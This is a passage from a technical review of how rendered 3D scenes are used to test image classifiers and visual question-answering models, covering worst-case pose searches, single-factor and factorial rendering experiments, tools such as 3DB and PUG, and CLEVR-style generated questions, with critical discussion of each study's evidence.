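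Inception-v3's errors often carried over to other networks. YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects and had trained on a different collection of photographs, was right on 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 had recognised but only 24.50% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified. Among poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% and ResNet-50 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is hardly evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses.

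Alcorn and colleagues compared the failures with real photographs. They collected 150 pictures from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each object, and placed their 3D models in matching poses. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renderings when the photograph showed an unusual view, but it classified about 45% correctly when the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture.

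The experiment shows that the renderer can reproduce many real failures, but a tester usually needs to know how often a failure on a rendering has a counterpart in a photograph. These 150 pairs cannot show this, because every photograph in them was already a failure, which ruled out false alarms. The 98.3% is also less impressive given that nearly all random poses fail anyway.

Alcorn and colleagues also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, and found frames in which Inception-v3 mislabelled objects seen from odd angles. Such failures occur outside the renderer, but the films do not show how common they are.

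### The worst case for each object

A random search over poses measures an average, though over an unusual distribution. Shu and colleagues replaced the average by the worst case for each object. If z_i is an object, y_i its label, g the renderer and ρ the simulator parameters, their measure is

E = (1/N) × Σ max over ρ in C of L( f(g(z_i, ρ)), y_i ),

where the sum runs over N objects. The measure still averages over objects, so a single hopeless object cannot determine the whole result. Each object, however, counts with the highest loss that any allowed camera position and lighting can produce.

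Nobody can try every setting, so Shu and colleagues approximate the maximum with a program they call an adversarial examiner. For each object it works as follows:

1. The examiner proposes a setting for the camera and the lamps.
2. Blender renders the object with that setting.
3. The classifier labels the image, and the program calculates the loss.
4. The examiner uses the setting and its loss to improve the next proposal.
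5. After T rounds, the program records the loss from the last round.

They built two examiners. One uses the policy gradient, the same kind of update that Ruiz and colleagues used to tune simulators. A small neural network chooses values for the nine adjustable factors one after another. Each choice can depend on the earlier ones, so the examiner can learn, for example, that a bright lamp matters mainly when the camera is low. The reward is minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct category. Rewards are therefore never positive, so every update makes the sampled settings less likely. The settings where the classifier gave the correct category a high probability lose the most, so probability gradually shifts to the settings where it does poorly.

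The other examiner uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the losses observed so far. For any untried setting, this model gives an estimated loss μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near settings already tried and large far from them. The examiner then chooses the setting with the highest value of

a(ρ) = μ(ρ) + κσ(ρ),

where κ controls how much it favours unexplored settings. The loss is again minus the probability of the correct category. With κ = 2, a setting with an estimate of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 0.1. It beats a better-known setting with −0.4 and 0.05, which scores −0.3. This method makes good use of a few images, but the calculation becomes expensive as the observations accumulate.

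The models were again AlexNet and ResNet-34, this time trained on ten ShapeNet renderings per object, with random camera positions and lighting. Shu and colleagues chose one validation object from each of the 55 categories, the one to which the network gave the highest probability of the correct category. The table shows the mean probability of the correct category after different numbers of rounds.

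| Rounds | AlexNet, policy gradient | AlexNet, Bayesian | ResNet-34, policy gradient | ResNet-34, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.98% | 60.05% | 69.03% | 64.19% |
| 100 | 65.91% | 43.58% | 68.58% | 54.89% |
| 300 | 18.92% | 29.98% | 38.86% | 48.07% |
| 500 | 2.27% | 25.43% | 13.13% | 45.55% |

The Bayesian examiner found weaknesses sooner, but the policy gradient eventually found worse ones. After 500 rounds, AlexNet assigned almost no probability to the correct category, even for the objects it recognised best. The table covers only those objects, so it does not describe typical ones, for which the results might well be worse.

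The procedure reports the loss from the last round, whereas the formula uses the highest loss. That is how AlexNet's figure could rise from 63.98% to 65.91% in the first 100 rounds. If the program had kept the worst result so far, the figure could not have risen. This difference may affect the Bayesian examiner most, since it deliberately spends some rounds on settings it has little data about, and it may partly explain why that examiner appears mild.

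To test whether the search finds real weaknesses, Shu and colleagues created one deliberately. They trained a ResNet-34 only on views within 30° of the horizontal, then let the examiner use views from any height. In a test with a can, the misclassified images formed two large groups, one seen from the top and one from the bottom, which matched the views left out of training. In another experiment, reducing the number of training images per object from ten to one lowered the mean probability after 200 rounds of the policy gradient from 63.81% to 18.92%. This result is harder to interpret, because a network trained on so few images would also do worse without the search.

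### Whether people recognise the same views

A uniform draw over rotations is as likely to produce an upside-down bus as an upright one, but photographers don't choose viewpoints uniformly. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a paper on estimating object poses, reports that the viewpoints in the ImageNet3D collection cluster sharply around the horizontal. A result like 3.09% could therefore be dismissed as a fact about strange pictures. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call assigning an arbitrary pose to a category an "ill-posed" task.

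The objection is partly that some views do not show what the object is, which makes the label invalid, and partly that a view may be clear but too rare to matter. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) similarly distinguishes accidental views, such as a painting seen edge-on, from merely uncommon ones, such as a cushion seen from an odd side.

Some of the failures involve invalid labels. Shu and colleagues meant to exclude views that make a label invalid, but they attribute the poor results for barrels and bowls to how alike the two look from below, and a person might confuse them too. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022), the best network mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark when the head was out of sight, and Abbas and Deny expect that people would do the same. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026),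 in discussing how generated 3D scenes are scored, points out that camera height and lighting can change what a human viewer can make out.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that most unusual poses are still recognisable to people. The researchers rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and in random rotations. Viewers chose between a correct and an incorrect name for each image. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. Five image classifiers averaged 99.6% on the upright objects but only 67.1% on the rotated ones, where guessing would score 50%.

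The five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% when Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects by no more than 10°, so the look of the renderings does not explain the gap.

The choice of test images put the networks at some disadvantage, because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified nearly half of the rotated images, and its mistakes served as the wrong names in those questions. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the rotations that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2% on those it had got wrong. People did about equally well on both sets.

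The 98.9% score is limited evidence because choosing between "stretcher" and "matchstick" is easier than naming the object without help, and the experimenters had left out objects that look the same from every side. The participants had also seen each image briefly in an earlier trial. In that trial, they saw the image for 40 milliseconds and scored 69.8% on rotated objects, about the same as the networks. With 150 milliseconds, they scored 88.4%. People seem to need time to recognize an object from an unusual angle, though Ollikka and colleagues found that even hurried people make different mistakes from the networks.

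The experiment also does not show that people would succeed on nearly all of Alcorn and colleagues' images, which varied the object's position and distance as well as its rotation. Inception-v3's correct answers were concentrated among objects close to the camera, so the small size of distant objects in the images probably explains part of its low score.

Abbas and Deny measured how such difficulties combine. They tested 38 networks on objects rotated around one axis at a time, and accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points compared with nearly upright views. When they rotated the objects around all three axes and also changed their size, it fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, the combined accuracy was close to the product of the separate accuracies, so a network that is right on 70% of rotations and 60% of sizes would be right on about 42% of images that vary both. Several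 moderate weaknesses can therefore combine to produce very low accuracy over a large space of poses.

### Rare views and real objects

Even if people can recognise most of the poses, one can still object that the poses are rare. Abbas and Deny tested this using films made by people walking around everyday objects. They took about 10,000 frames from ten categories and compared the networks' accuracy on them with their accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower on the frames, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs.

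The comparison changes the backgrounds and the individual objects as well as the viewpoint, so it does not isolate the effect of pose. But it gives a much better idea than the 3.09% figure of how much pose errors reduce accuracy in ordinary use, because someone walking around a chair sees its back and sides but hardly ever its underside. The low figure from random poses would matter more for a robot that finds chairs lying on the floor, or a car that encounters an overturned lorry.

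Rarity cannot explain every failure, though. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks on about half a million renderings with evenly distributed camera positions and lighting. They then took correctly classified images and searched for errors at nearby camera and light settings within the same ranges. They used an evolution strategy, which draws a group of settings, keeps the most harmful ones and centres the next group on them. It found an error in over 71% of cases by changing the camera's position, by an average of 1.83%, and in 42% by changing the light.

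These networks had trained on exactly the distribution that the search explored, so unfamiliar kinds of view don't explain their errors. But many of them were mediocre to start with. A ResNet was right on only 75% of new images of the objects it had trained on, which makes it less surprising to find misclassified images close to correctly classified ones. Shu and colleagues' results have the same strength and a similar weakness, because their training images covered the full range of camera positions but included only ten images of each object.

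### Newer models

The image classifiers in the three early studies date from 2012 to 2016, and some later models do far better. Ollikka and colleagues gave their two-choice test to several models that accept both images and text. On rotated objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, close to the human score of 98.9%. GPT-4o scored 84.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%, which is below chance. All had scored above 92% on upright objects. By 2024, not all image models recognized rotated objects poorly, so Inception-v3's results can't be assumed to hold for current models without a new test.

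An average over random rotations can hide individual poses that a classifier gets wrong. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches for such poses starting from ordinary photographs. The program cuts out the object, reconstructs it in three dimensions, turns, moves or resizes it, and puts it back into the picture. The search also uses an evolution strategy, and a separate network scores how natural each image looks so that the search does not settle on distorted ones. The researchers restricted the changes to a range meant to keep the objects recognisable to people.

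One version of OpenCLIP, which matches images with descriptions, was right on 98.0% of the original photographs, 62.6% after random changes and 18.0% after the search. GPT-4o's accuracy in answering questions about pictures fell from 75.4% to 56.3% with random changes, and to 50.3% with a search that used another model in its place. Random changes alone were enough to cause most of GPT-4o's drop.

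Ruan and colleagues also tested whether simulated failures occur with real objects, which the early studies had not done. They chose 12 everyday objects that OpenCLIP recognised in every ordinary photograph and searched for poses in which it failed on every generated image. Then they filmed the real objects in those poses. OpenCLIP classified 51.3% of the 3,807 frames correctly.

The poses did cause errors in real frames, but only about half as often as in the generated images. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between generated and real images and to small variations in the camera. Some of the frames that OpenCLIP got right may therefore show a slightly different pose, in which case they are not strictly false alarms. The 51.3% is also much less certain than the number of frames suggests, because the frames show only 12 objects.

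Tests of models from 2025 and 2026 have mostly measured how well they judge rotation itself. In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to say how far a photograph had been turned. Both models were correct at 90°, 180° and 270° for only 5 of the 50 photographs in the smaller test set. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open-source models could usually tell whether an object had rotated, with an average score of 84.2%. When they had to judge roughly how far, they scored 39.2%, against 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people.

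Networks do better on some other spatial tasks. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) used sets of images in which one object differed in shape from the others. VGGT, a network trained on multiple views of scenes, picked out the odd one about as well as people did, scoring 83.0% to their 78.9% on a scale where guessing scores zero. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether networks could mark the outline of an object from a new viewpoint. DINOv3 was generally the best, but for coat racks and guitar stands it was among the worst at the most extreme angles.

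None of these tests measures whether a model can name an object. A model may recognise a chair from any side and still be unable to distinguish a 60° turn from a 90° one, so poor scores on judging angles are weak evidence that newer models would mislabel a rotated bus.

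## Changing one property of a rendered scene at a time

A search can find a picture of a bus that a classifier gets wrong, but that picture usually differs from a correctly classified one in several ways. Controlled variation can show which difference matters. If the model's answer changes when a tester turns the table from white to brown and leaves the rest of the scene alone, the colour of the table caused the change. Let a be the property of interest, s everything else in the scene, g the renderer and y the label. The effect of changing a from a₀ to a₁ is

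Δ(s) = L( f(g(a₁, s)), y ) − L( f(g(a₀, s)), y ).

The effect may differ from scene to scene, so testers usually repeat the comparison in many scenes and average the results.

### Why photographs rarely allow this

*PUG* (2023) presents several collections of images made with a video-game engine. In one example, the same elephant appears on a road and in a museum. If a classifier recognises the elephant only on the road, the change of background caused the error. Two ordinary photographs would probably also show different elephants from different angles, so the error could have other causes.

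ObjectNet is a set of photographs of household objects in which the photographers deliberately varied the viewpoint, rotation and background. But as Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAPS*, it has only a few settings for each property and offers no way to change one while holding the others fixed.

A renderer can change one property of a scene while keeping nearly everything else fixed. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), a study of what vision models encode about viewing direction, rendered the same views repeatedly with identical cameras and object positions. Only the position of the light changed in one set of images, only the colours of the objects in another, and only the floor in a third. In a further set, all three changed, along with the objects' shapes.

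Changing one setting in a rendering program may change several things in the picture. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* reports how the scores that vision models gave to 3D scenes changed under eight lighting maps, panoramic pictures that a renderer uses as a light source. The maps' brightness had a correlation of 0.84 with the change in score, but the maps also differed in other ways, so brightness may not be the cause.

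### Two changes that matter only together

Suppose a tester renders a mug in many poses under four conditions, and a classifier gets these shares of the images right:

| | Plain background | Cluttered background |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 96% | 93% |
| Dim light | 94% | 41% |

A tester who starts with bright light and a plain background and changes one property at a time will see accuracy fall by 2 points in dim light and by 3 points with clutter, so neither change looks important. With both changes, accuracy is 41%, though it would be 91% if the two effects added up.

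The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the settings of the other factors. Dimming the light lowers accuracy by 2 points on a plain background and by 52 on a cluttered one, so its main effect is −27 points. The main effect of clutter is −28 points. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. Here, the effect of dimming differs between the two backgrounds by −52 − (−2) = −50 points. The main effects alone would be misleading, because dimming the light does not lower accuracy by 27 points on either background.

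To find an interaction between properties, the tester has to render combinations of them, and the number of combinations grows quickly. One collection in *PUG* contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. Another has 724 objects and more properties but varies only one property at a time, so it needs 122 images per object, or 88,328 in total. Rendering every combination would have required about 6.6 billion images.

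### How 3DB works

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, describe a program that can do both kinds of test. It works in five steps:

1. The tester collects 3D meshes, which are digital models of object surfaces, and a set of environments to put them in.
2. The tester chooses which properties may change. Some changes, such as pose, zoom and texture, affect the scene before rendering, and others affect the finished image.
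3. A search policy decides which combinations to render. The built-in policies go through a grid or choose at random, but testers can add their own, including a worst-case search.
4. The tester loads the model under test, and the program runs it on every image and records the result along with the settings.
5. A dashboard shows the failures, the accuracy for each object and the averages over all objects and environments.

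Since the program records every setting, a tester can group the same images by zoom, background or both. Leclerc and colleagues used it to examine ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The network classified 69.8% of the validation photographs correctly. The researchers collected objects from 16 ImageNet categories.

### Backgrounds, textures and coffee

In the first test, the objects appeared in 20 environments at random positions, rotations and sizes. Average accuracy was five times as high in a factory yard as on a grey pier. The background mattered much more for an orange or a lemon than for a tennis ball.

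Leclerc and colleagues then rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. Accuracy was highest in environments tagged as skies, fields or mountains and lowest in those tagged indoor, city or building, although a network that relied on context should recognise mugs best indoors, where people usually photograph them. The researchers attribute this pattern to clutter, since accuracy was lower where the background contained more edges. The explanation is plausible, but each environment also lit the mug, so the test did not separate the effect of the background from that of the lighting.

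Another test varied both background and zoom. The network was generally very accurate on the orange at twice the normal size, but it failed at that size in one brightly lit mountain scene. Averaging over backgrounds would have hidden this failure, as would testing zoom against a single background.

To test the effect of texture, they covered eight objects with seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile. Among images that the network had classified correctly with the original texture, the new textures lowered accuracy by 90% to 95%. The network's answers usually fitted the skin better than the shape. Because all the images started out correct, accuracy could only fall, but that alone doesn't explain such a large drop. Other textures might do less harm. ImageNet has categories for zebras and tigers, so the skins gave the network another label to choose, which plain wood might not have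 done.

Leclerc and colleagues unexpectedly found that the network recognised the mug less often when its inside was visible. Most mugs in ImageNet photographs contain coffee, and the rendered one was empty, so they added a setting that filled it with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every liquid from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water made "bucket" more common, and adding milk made "cup" or "pill bottle" more common. The test took one person less than a day.

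### A baseline for each object

A drop in accuracy is meaningful only in relation to a starting point. Leclerc and colleagues rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background and compared the network's accuracy with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same category. These are their figures for eight objects:

| Object | Easy renderings | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% |
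| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |

The two columns have similar averages, 69.0% and 65.8%, but the network's accuracy on a single object often differs between renderings and photographs. It recognises the banana more accurately as a rendering, probably because an easy view on a white background is simpler than most photographs. For the bowl, accuracy is 66.5 percentage points lower on renderings. Something about that 3D model, or the way the program draws it, makes it hard to recognise even before the tester changes anything.

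If a tester rotated the bowl, measured an accuracy of 15% and compared this with the 84% for photographs, rotation would appear to lower accuracy by 69 points. Compared with the easy renderings, it lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. An object with a very low baseline can also hide a harmful change, because its accuracy has little room to fall. Leclerc and colleagues say that the network classified the objects "at a reasonable rate" in easy views, but this is hard to accept for the bowl and the mug. The mug was also the object they used in the tests with 408 backgrounds and with liquids. The liquids clearly changed the network's answers, but a mug that the network recognised more reliably would have been a better choice.

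The figures in *PUG* have the same problem. A ResNet-50 classified 81.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 29.5% of the rendered images in which the background varied. The 52-point gap combines the effect of changing the background with the effect of using rendered objects.

### Recreating the scenes in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues also checked whether ResNet-18 made the same errors on real objects. They furnished a studio and built a 3D model of it, matching the shapes, materials and light. They used objects that already had 3D models or that they could scan, and adjusted the models' textures by hand to look more realistic. Then they rendered the objects in many realistic positions in the virtual room and chose ten scenes for each object, five that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified.

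To recreate a scene, the researchers put the real object roughly in place and used a phone app to lay the rendering over the camera's view. They moved the object until it matched the rendering, then photographed it. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

If the simulation had been uninformative, simulated and real results would have agreed about half the time, because half of the chosen scenes were simulated failures. So 85% agreement is good evidence that the renderings predicted real errors. The share of simulated failures that were false alarms was 15% if the disagreements were evenly divided between simulated failures and successes, and 30% if they were all among the failures. Either rate is lower than in the test by Ruan and colleagues, where OpenCLIP was right on about half of the real frames filmed in poses that had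 always failed in generated images. Leclerc and colleagues matched each photograph closely to one rendering, which probably helped.

Agreement was better for objects such as the bowl, mug and sandal than for metal ones such as the hammer and drill. Scanning does not capture reflections well and tends to record them as part of the object's colour. This comparison is tentative because there were only ten scenes per object, and Leclerc and colleagues say it needs a larger study.

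The check covered changes in an object's position and rotation in one specially prepared room, but not the downloaded environments, the animal skins or the liquids. In the 2022 version of the paper, Leclerc and colleagues add that the method needs high-quality 3D models and that a scene with a single object against a background may be too simple to be fully realistic.

### Comparing two kinds of network

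Developers may also want to know which of two networks copes better with a change. Ordinary accuracy on rendered images is a poor guide, because one network may simply be better at recognising rendered objects. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, deal with this by giving each network its own baseline. They choose an easy reference condition, keep only the scenes that the network gets right there, and measure how many it still gets right after a change:

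C(θ) = (scenes right in both the reference condition and condition θ) / (scenes right in the reference condition).

Ruiz and colleagues compared ConvNext, a convolutional network, with Swin, a vision transformer. They used five pairs of networks, each matched in size and with similar accuracy on ImageNet photographs. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, so it combines neighbouring pixels first. A transformer divides the image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence others.

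The dataset has 272,000 images of 92 objects in a simulated kitchen, with 27 kinds of lighting. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among the network's five best guesses. A stricter rule would have marked some reasonable answers as errors, because the objects stood on a dining table and "dining table" is itself an ImageNet category.

| How the scene changed | Result |
|---|---|
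| Another object moved across in front | Similar overall; Swin slightly ahead, most clearly when the object was most hidden |
| The object shrank to as little as a fifth of its size | ConvNext well ahead in three pairs; little difference in the other two |
| The camera moved from level with the object to directly above | ConvNext ahead in views from above; mixed results in low views |
| The camera moved around the object | ConvNext ahead at nearly all angles |
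| The object turned in place | ConvNext ahead on average, by a smaller margin |

Every network became much less accurate as the scenes differed more from the reference condition. Larger networks and those trained on more data generally did better. The best one, a large ConvNext, kept about 73% of its correct answers when the camera moved from 45° to directly overhead.

The last two rows of the table help separate the effect of viewing angle from that of lighting. When the camera moves around an object, it captures a different side and may also face a bright window. When the object turns in place, the camera and lights stay fixed. ConvNext's lead was smaller when the object turned, so Ruiz and colleagues infer that ConvNext also copes better with changes in lighting.

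The occlusion result is the least certain. A test on real photographs with randomly removed patches supports it, since Swin did slightly better than ConvNext when few patches were missing and much better when most were. But the paper's supplement describes a newer version, Swin V2, as less robust to occlusion than ConvNext, and reports that the two versions of Swin respond to occlusion almost identically. Together, these statements are hard to reconcile with Swin's lead in the main experiment.

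Measuring each network against its own baseline removes failures already present in the reference condition, but it can make the comparison between networks unfair. Suppose network A recognises 80 of 100 scenes at first and 60 of those after a change, while network B recognises 60 and then 50 of those. B keeps 83% of its correct answers and A only 75%, yet A is still right on more scenes. A's initial successes may have included harder objects that B never recognised. Comparing networks only on scenes that both recognise in the reference condition would avoid the problem. It is probably small for the largest networks, which recognised 93.8% (ConvNext) and 90.5% (Swin) of the full-size objects.

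The method also cannot correct for a simulator that draws some conditions, such as dim light, less realistically than others. Ruiz and colleagues tried to reduce the simulator's influence by training the networks further on bright, standard views of the simulated objects. ConvNext still did better than Swin on rotated objects, although some small ConvNext networks failed badly when the object faced backwards. The further training changed the networks' weights, so these results support the comparison between the two designs more than they validate the results for the original networks.

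### Designed experiments

Testing every combination is often impractical, and testing one change at a time misses interactions between changes. Statisticians have long used designed experiments as a compromise, and Sarkar proposes using them to test vision models. In a factorial design with two settings per factor, five factors have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A fractional design tests only a carefully chosen subset of them.

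Sarkar's example uses eight runs. Each factor has two settings, coded as −1 and +1. The runs cover all eight combinations of factors A, B and C, while D is the product of A and B, and E is the product of A and C. Each factor is at −1 in four runs and at +1 in the other four, so the tester can estimate its main effect by comparing the average results of the two groups.

The drawback of this saving is that the estimate for D also includes any interaction between A and B, because D is +1 exactly when A and B have the same sign. Suppose A is the light and B the background from the mug example, and D is the height of the camera, which has no effect. Accuracy averages (96 + 41) / 2 = 68.5% when A and B match and (94 + 93) / 2 = 93.5% when they differ. The tester would wrongly conclude that changing the camera's height lowers accuracy by 25 points.

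*Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* lists this design as resolution III, with no clear effects, so interactions between two factors can distort the main effects. Sarkar wrongly calls it resolution IV, which would rule this out. Sixteen runs, with E set to the product of the other four factors, would separate the main effects and the two-factor interactions from one another if interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

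The mistake did not affect the experiments, because Sarkar ran them on larger balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images. They therefore do not show how well eight images would work. For each factor, the analysis groups the images by setting and calculates

F = (variation in loss between groups) / (variation in loss within groups),

with each part adjusted for the number of groups and images. A value near 1 suggests that the factor has no main effect.

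In the experiment with 400 images, a network trained on 500 simple scenes had to assign each pixel to an object or the background. The training scenes varied only in the objects' material. Background complexity had the highest F value (89.8), followed by light strength (10.3) and occlusion (5.9). Material had an F of 1.5, which was not statistically significant. These results are consistent with the network being sensitive to properties that did not vary in training, although camera angle was also constant in training and had no significant effect.

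The other experiment used simple pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. In the training images, squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the shapes appeared at only 5 of 40 possible rotations. The trained network classified 49.9% of balanced test images correctly. Rotation had an F of 45.9. But horizontal position had an F of only 2.1, which was lower than the 5.8 for size, a property Sarkar had not tied to shape.

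The value for position can be so low because position interacts with shape. A network that judged shape purely by position would call everything on the left a square. In a balanced test, it would be right about a third of the time on the left, and equally often in the middle and on the right. Its average loss would be the same everywhere, so F for position would be close to 1 even though the network used nothing else. The tester would see the failure only by looking at shape and position together. Sarkar acknowledges that the analysis covers main effects only, but still treats the fall in F from 2.1 to 1.0 after retraining as proof, rather than weak evidence, that the network had stopped relying on position.

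F also does not measure how much harm a factor does. In the experiment with scenes, further training raised the network's score from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect, yet F for the camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar thinks the network became more sensitive to the camera. It may have, but the remaining errors were tiny, and even a very small effect can produce a large F when there is little other variation.

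Galella and colleagues include interactions in their analysis of 20 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They collected 2,618 3D models and used those from 100 categories to test the classifiers. For each object they rendered 5,000 images, varying nine properties of the camera, light and background at the same time. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each property into 5,000 slices and uses every slice once, so the images cover each range evenly without forming a complete grid.

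They measured the margin m, which is the classifier's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other. A positive margin means a correct answer. For each classifier and object, they fitted the formula

m ≈ b₀ + Σ b_i x_i + Σ b_ii x_i² + Σ b_ij x_i x_j,

where the x's are the scene properties. The b_i describe straight-line effects, the b_ii allow for curves, and the b_ij describe interactions between pairs.

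Distance from the camera had the largest linear effect on average. Camera height had a strongly curved effect, with margins falling steeply in very high and very low views. Both were among the three most important properties for every classifier. Galella and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of such views in ImageNet. That may be part of the reason, but the small size of distant objects in the image probably matters too, as it did for Inception-v3. The researchers confirmed that, for nearly every object, another program could find at least one view that a classifier labelled correctly (2,605 of 2,618 objects for one transformer), but this does not show that people could recognise the distant views.

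ConvNext's pattern of sensitivities was closer to the transformers' than to that of older convolutional networks. So the differences that Ruiz and colleagues found between ConvNext and Swin may be weak evidence of how convolutional networks and transformers differ in general.

The importance of a property also depends on how far the tester varies it. Galella and colleagues found that lighting mattered less than the camera, but in *PUG*, all eleven models had their lowest accuracy, between 3.3% and 19.1%, on images with varied lighting. The results may differ because the two collections cover different ranges of lighting.

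## Generated tests for visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, such as "How many red cubes are there?" A simulator that generates such a test must supply the image, a question that makes sense for it, and the correct answer. The simulator renders the image from a description of the scene, so a program can compute the answer from the same description.

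Generated tests avoid a weakness of questions that people write about photographs. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "What covers the ground?" People often ask this when there is snow in the picture, so a model can learn to answer "snow" without using the image.

### A question written as a program

A CLEVR image shows three to ten objects. Each is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, one of two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and one of eight colours. The generator chooses these properties and the positions at random and stores them in a scene graph, which lists the objects and how they are placed relative to one another. Blender then draws the scene.

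Words like "behind" are vague in everyday use, so Johnson and colleagues define them strictly. They project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground and count one object as behind another if it lies further along that direction.

Every question comes with a program built from small functions. In one of their scenes, a small brown cube stands at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" In its program, each function passes its result on to the next:

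scene → filter_shape [cylinder] → unique → relate [behind] → filter_shape [cube] → unique → query_color

The functions work as follows:

1. *scene* returns all three objects.
2. *filter_shape* keeps only cylinders, which leaves one object.
3. *unique* confirms that there is exactly one and passes it on.
4. *relate* returns everything behind the cylinder, which is the large cube.
5. *filter_shape* keeps only cubes, which changes nothing here.
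6. *unique* confirms again that one object is left.
7. *query_color* looks up its colour in the scene graph and returns "brown".

If two cubes stood behind the cylinder, "the cube" would be ambiguous. The *unique* function would then raise an error, and the generator would reject the question as ill-posed. It also rejects degenerate questions, in which part of the wording is unnecessary. For example, if the scene had only one cube, the question would not need to mention the cylinder.

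The questions come from 90 families. Each family has one program with blanks and, on average, four ways of phrasing the question. The generator discards some questions so that the possible answers within a family come up about equally often. The full dataset has 100,000 images and almost a million questions, of which 853,554 are distinct.

A model can still answer correctly without following every step. In the example, both cubes are brown, so a model that ignored the cylinder and picked either cube would be right. Johnson and colleagues detect such cases by removing parts of the program and checking whether the answer stays the same. The shortest program that still gives the right answer is the effective question. Here it is "What color is the cube?", which takes four functions instead of seven. When they tested several models on questions about an object's properties, errors were more common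 for longer effective questions, but the length of the original question made no clear difference.

### Changing the scene but not the question

Zeng and colleagues used their gradient search on IEP, a model that other researchers had trained on CLEVR. IEP turns each question into a program and assembles a neural network to carry it out. They targeted 100 test images for which IEP had answered every question correctly. The table shows how often the search with the differentiable renderer produced a wrong answer, and how much the successful searches changed the image.

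| What the search could change | Success rate | Size of the image change (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pixels | 96.33% | 2.1 |
| Surface normals | 83.67% | 6.8 |
| Lighting | 48.67% | 9.5 |
| Material | 8.33% | 12.3 |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 90.67% | 8.8 |

The order is the same as for the object classifiers, but changes in lighting succeeded much more often. This doesn't show that IEP is more fragile, because the scenes and the task were different too.

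Changes in material worked about as well on other questions as on questions about material, because the limit on visible changes kept them from making rubber look like metal.

In a second experiment, Blender rendered the scenes, and the search could change properties such as the lamps and the objects' colours and positions. This search found a failure for 22 of the 100 targets within 500 steps. Zeng and colleagues stopped it there to save computation, so 22 is a minimum. A search over pixels found failures for 66 targets within 500 steps and 93 within 1,200.

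Some of the wrong answers did not fit the question. For example, IEP once answered "no" when asked about the shape of an object. A model given only the question would have answered with a shape, so a change to the image can also disrupt how a model uses the question.

Changing colours can invalidate a test's label. Suppose the question asks for the colour of a red cube. If the search turns the cube brown, "brown" becomes the right answer, and a test that still expects "red" will record a false failure. A question about the number of red cubes has the same problem. In many of the successful cases, the search had mainly changed the colour of the object the question was about.

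Zeng and colleagues dealt with this partly by penalising visible changes. The search tried to minimise

P + λ‖ΔY‖²,

where P is the probability of the original answer, ΔY is the change in the image and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They used λ = 0.5, compared with 0.1 for object classification. They also inspected the images themselves and judged that the original answers were still correct.

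The inspection matters more than the penalty, because the penalty adds up the changes over the whole image. A small cube covers few pixels, so its colour can change considerably without raising the penalty much. It would have been better to ask people who did not know the expected answers, and to count only the images for which they gave the original answer.

Moving an object can also change the correct answer, for instance when a cube ends up in front of the cylinder instead of behind it. The tester can then run the question's program again on the new positions. This does not work for colour, because the search varies the amounts of red, green and blue continuously and CLEVR has only eight colour names, so someone has to decide where, for example, red ends and brown begins.

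### Guessing, seeing and reasoning

A model may answer wrongly because it misperceives an object, incorrectly combines what it has perceived, or guesses from the wording of the question. Generated scenes let a tester examine each cause separately.

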